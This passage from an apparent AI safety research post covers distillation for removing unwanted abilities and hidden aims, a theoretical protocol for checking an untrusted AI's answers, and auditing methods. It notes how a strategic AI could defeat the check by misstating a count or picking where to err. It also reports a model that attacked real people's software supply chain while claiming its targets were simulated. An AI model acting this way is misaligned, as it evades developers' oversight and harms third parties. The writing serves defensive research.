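In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed how little a model's outputs reveal about this. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

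Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly, so testing their outputs would hardly have told them apart. The researchers then fine-tuned each on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the result most favourable to the attacker. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. A similar arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, gave the same result.

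In practice, a developer doesn't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models that had gone through one of three ordinary unlearning methods. They distilled each into a new model that started from random weights. The new models resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

The protection distillation gives depends on how well unlearning has suppressed the ability in the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The weakest method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from that teacher gave less protection.

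Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the teacher's weights instead of discarding them, and then distilling the undamaged teacher into the damaged copy:

new weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the student starts as the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Most experiments used β = 0.1. With that value and α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage makes the removal harder to undo but requires more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

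This supports the second half of Westover and colleagues' argument, since a student can acquire a teacher's visible skills without an ability that the teacher never shows. It is less encouraging about misalignment, because Lee and colleagues knew which ability they wanted to remove, and their distillation data included Korean text on which the teacher behaved as if it knew no Korean. A developer who suspects a hidden aim doesn't know which situations bring it out, so the data may not cover them. The owl experiments also show that a tendency can pass through data that never mentions it. The students in those experiments started from the teacher's own base model, while Lee and colleagues' robust students started from random or heavily damaged weights. Anyone distilling to remove misalignment therefore has good reason to start the student from such weights, although nobody has tested whether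 this removes a hidden aim.

### Catching one wrong answer from an untrusted AI

A mathematical result shows what a developer could guarantee with help from the untrusted AI itself. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* describes a game in which a target function g gives the right answer to every input. The developer can look up some of these answers before deployment, for instance by asking people, but not afterwards. The AI supplies a copy, f. At one random input, x*, a wrong answer would be catastrophic, and the developer doesn't know which input this is. The AI has unlimited computing power, while the developer can do only a practical amount of computation. During deployment, the developer flags inputs on which f might be wrong, and has to meet two conditions:

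- If f is a perfect copy and the AI has been honest throughout, the developer flags only a small share of inputs.
- If f is wrong at x*, the developer flags x*.

The developer also knows that g belongs to some large set of N functions, each with a manageable description. Before deployment, the developer looks up g's answers to k random inputs. Let S be the set of functions that match all of these answers. A function that differs from g on more than a fraction δ of inputs matches all k answers with a probability of at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is below e^(−δk). The chance that any such function is left in S is therefore at most

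N × e^(−δk)

Suppose each function is described by 1,000 bits, so that N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and δ is 0.1%. With 700,000 samples, the chance that some function in S disagrees with g on more than 0.1% of inputs is about 0.1%. Otherwise, every function in S agrees with g on at least 99.9% of inputs. On an average input, at most 0.1% of S is then wrong, so more than 10% of S can be wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

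The developer can now check f by requiring the AI to prove, for each new input x, that at least 90% of the functions in S agree with f at x. If the AI can't, or if it ever cheats, the developer flags the input. When f is a perfect copy, an honest AI can give this proof on at least 99% of inputs. When f is wrong at x*, there is a 99% chance that at least 90% of the functions in S are right there, so at most 10% agree with f and the AI can't give the proof.

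The developer can't check the AI's count by going through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, so the method relies on interactive proofs, in which the checker asks random questions that a liar will almost certainly fail. Suppose S has 1,000 functions. The developer uses a random rule to sort functions into 1,000 buckets, picks one bucket, and asks the AI for a function in it that matches the samples and agrees with f at x. If 900 functions qualify, the AI can find one about 59% of the time. If 100 qualify, it can do so about 10% of the time. A few dozen rounds are enough to distinguish the two cases, and the developer only has to check the functions the AI hands over.

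An AI could defeat this test by understating the size of S. If it gave the size as 100, the developer would use 100 buckets, and 100 functions that agree with a wrong answer would look like nearly the whole set. The AI therefore has to prove the size of S before deployment. A classic theorem in computer science guarantees that such a proof exists, because counting S by trying every function takes little memory, though an enormous amount of time.

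Real language models fall far short of these assumptions. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters allows about 2^(128 billion) functions, so the same formula gives a requirement of about 89 trillion trusted answers. No real AI could count S at that scale. The AI must also supply a proof for every input during deployment, although the developer can send the random questions in advance so each proof takes only one message.

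The assumption that x* is random matters most when the teacher is strategic. The samples determine g's answer on nearly all inputs, but a teacher that could choose where to be wrong would pick one of the few exceptions, such as a request unlike any of the samples. The post lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the AI's impossible computations and its role during deployment. For now, the theorem mainly shows that a much weaker checker can get reliable help from an AI it doesn't trust.

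### Which tests to run on the student

Good behaviour on the distillation tasks is weak evidence that a student is safe, because training selected for that behaviour. The two students that matched the oracle behaved almost identically but differed in what they could quickly relearn. A student's behaviour can also depend on context. In one of the experiments on lost capability, each training example carried one of two labels, and the student's mathematics got worse under only one of them, so a developer who tested under the other would have missed the loss.

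Tests of the finished student should cover subjects and formats that the distillation data did not. They should also include hard problems with many steps, because multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of reasoning ability. The developer should give the same tests to the student's starting model and to a control student trained by a trusted teacher on the same prompts. A fault that appears only in the suspect teacher's student probably came from that teacher.

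The student also needs tasks in which it can act, with working tools and enough turns to investigate first, because asking it what it would do isn't enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where a model under evaluation tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. In simulated replications, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

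A short fine-tuning attack can reveal what ordinary tests miss. The developer trains copies of the student and the control student on a small amount of harmful data, at several learning rates, and compares how quickly each one changes. If, after 50 steps, the student gives harmful answers 30% of the time and the control 2%, the student probably kept something that its normal behaviour didn't show. Lee and colleagues used this kind of test for abilities. How well it detects hidden aims is less certain, because a sound student could also learn bad behaviour quickly.

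Before relying on an audit that finds no fault, the developer should check whether it can detect a known one. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) does this with a game in which one team prepares pairs of models, one normal and one misaligned, and another team tries to identify the misaligned one. The second team starts with almost no information and receives hints about the fault during the game. A developer can do the same by distilling from a deliberately misaligned teacher and checking whether the audit picks out its student. If the audit fails, or needs hints that the developer wouldn't have in a real case, then finding no fault in the real student is only weak evidence that it has none.

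When a student fails a test, the developer also needs to find out why. *Model Incrimination* (ICML 2026) points out that a model can do something alarming because it is confused, and begins each investigation by listing possible causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the aim as either clearing the model or building a convincing case against it. The developer can change one thing at a time, such as removing an ambiguous instruction or repeating the distillation with another teacher, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

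The developer should also keep some tests back until the end. Distillation takes little enough compute to repeat that a developer may be tempted to keep adjusting the data and retraining until a student passes. If each misaligned student independently has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five will pass is 83%. Tests that weren't used to choose the student give a fairer result, as long as the developer doesn't retrain until those pass too.
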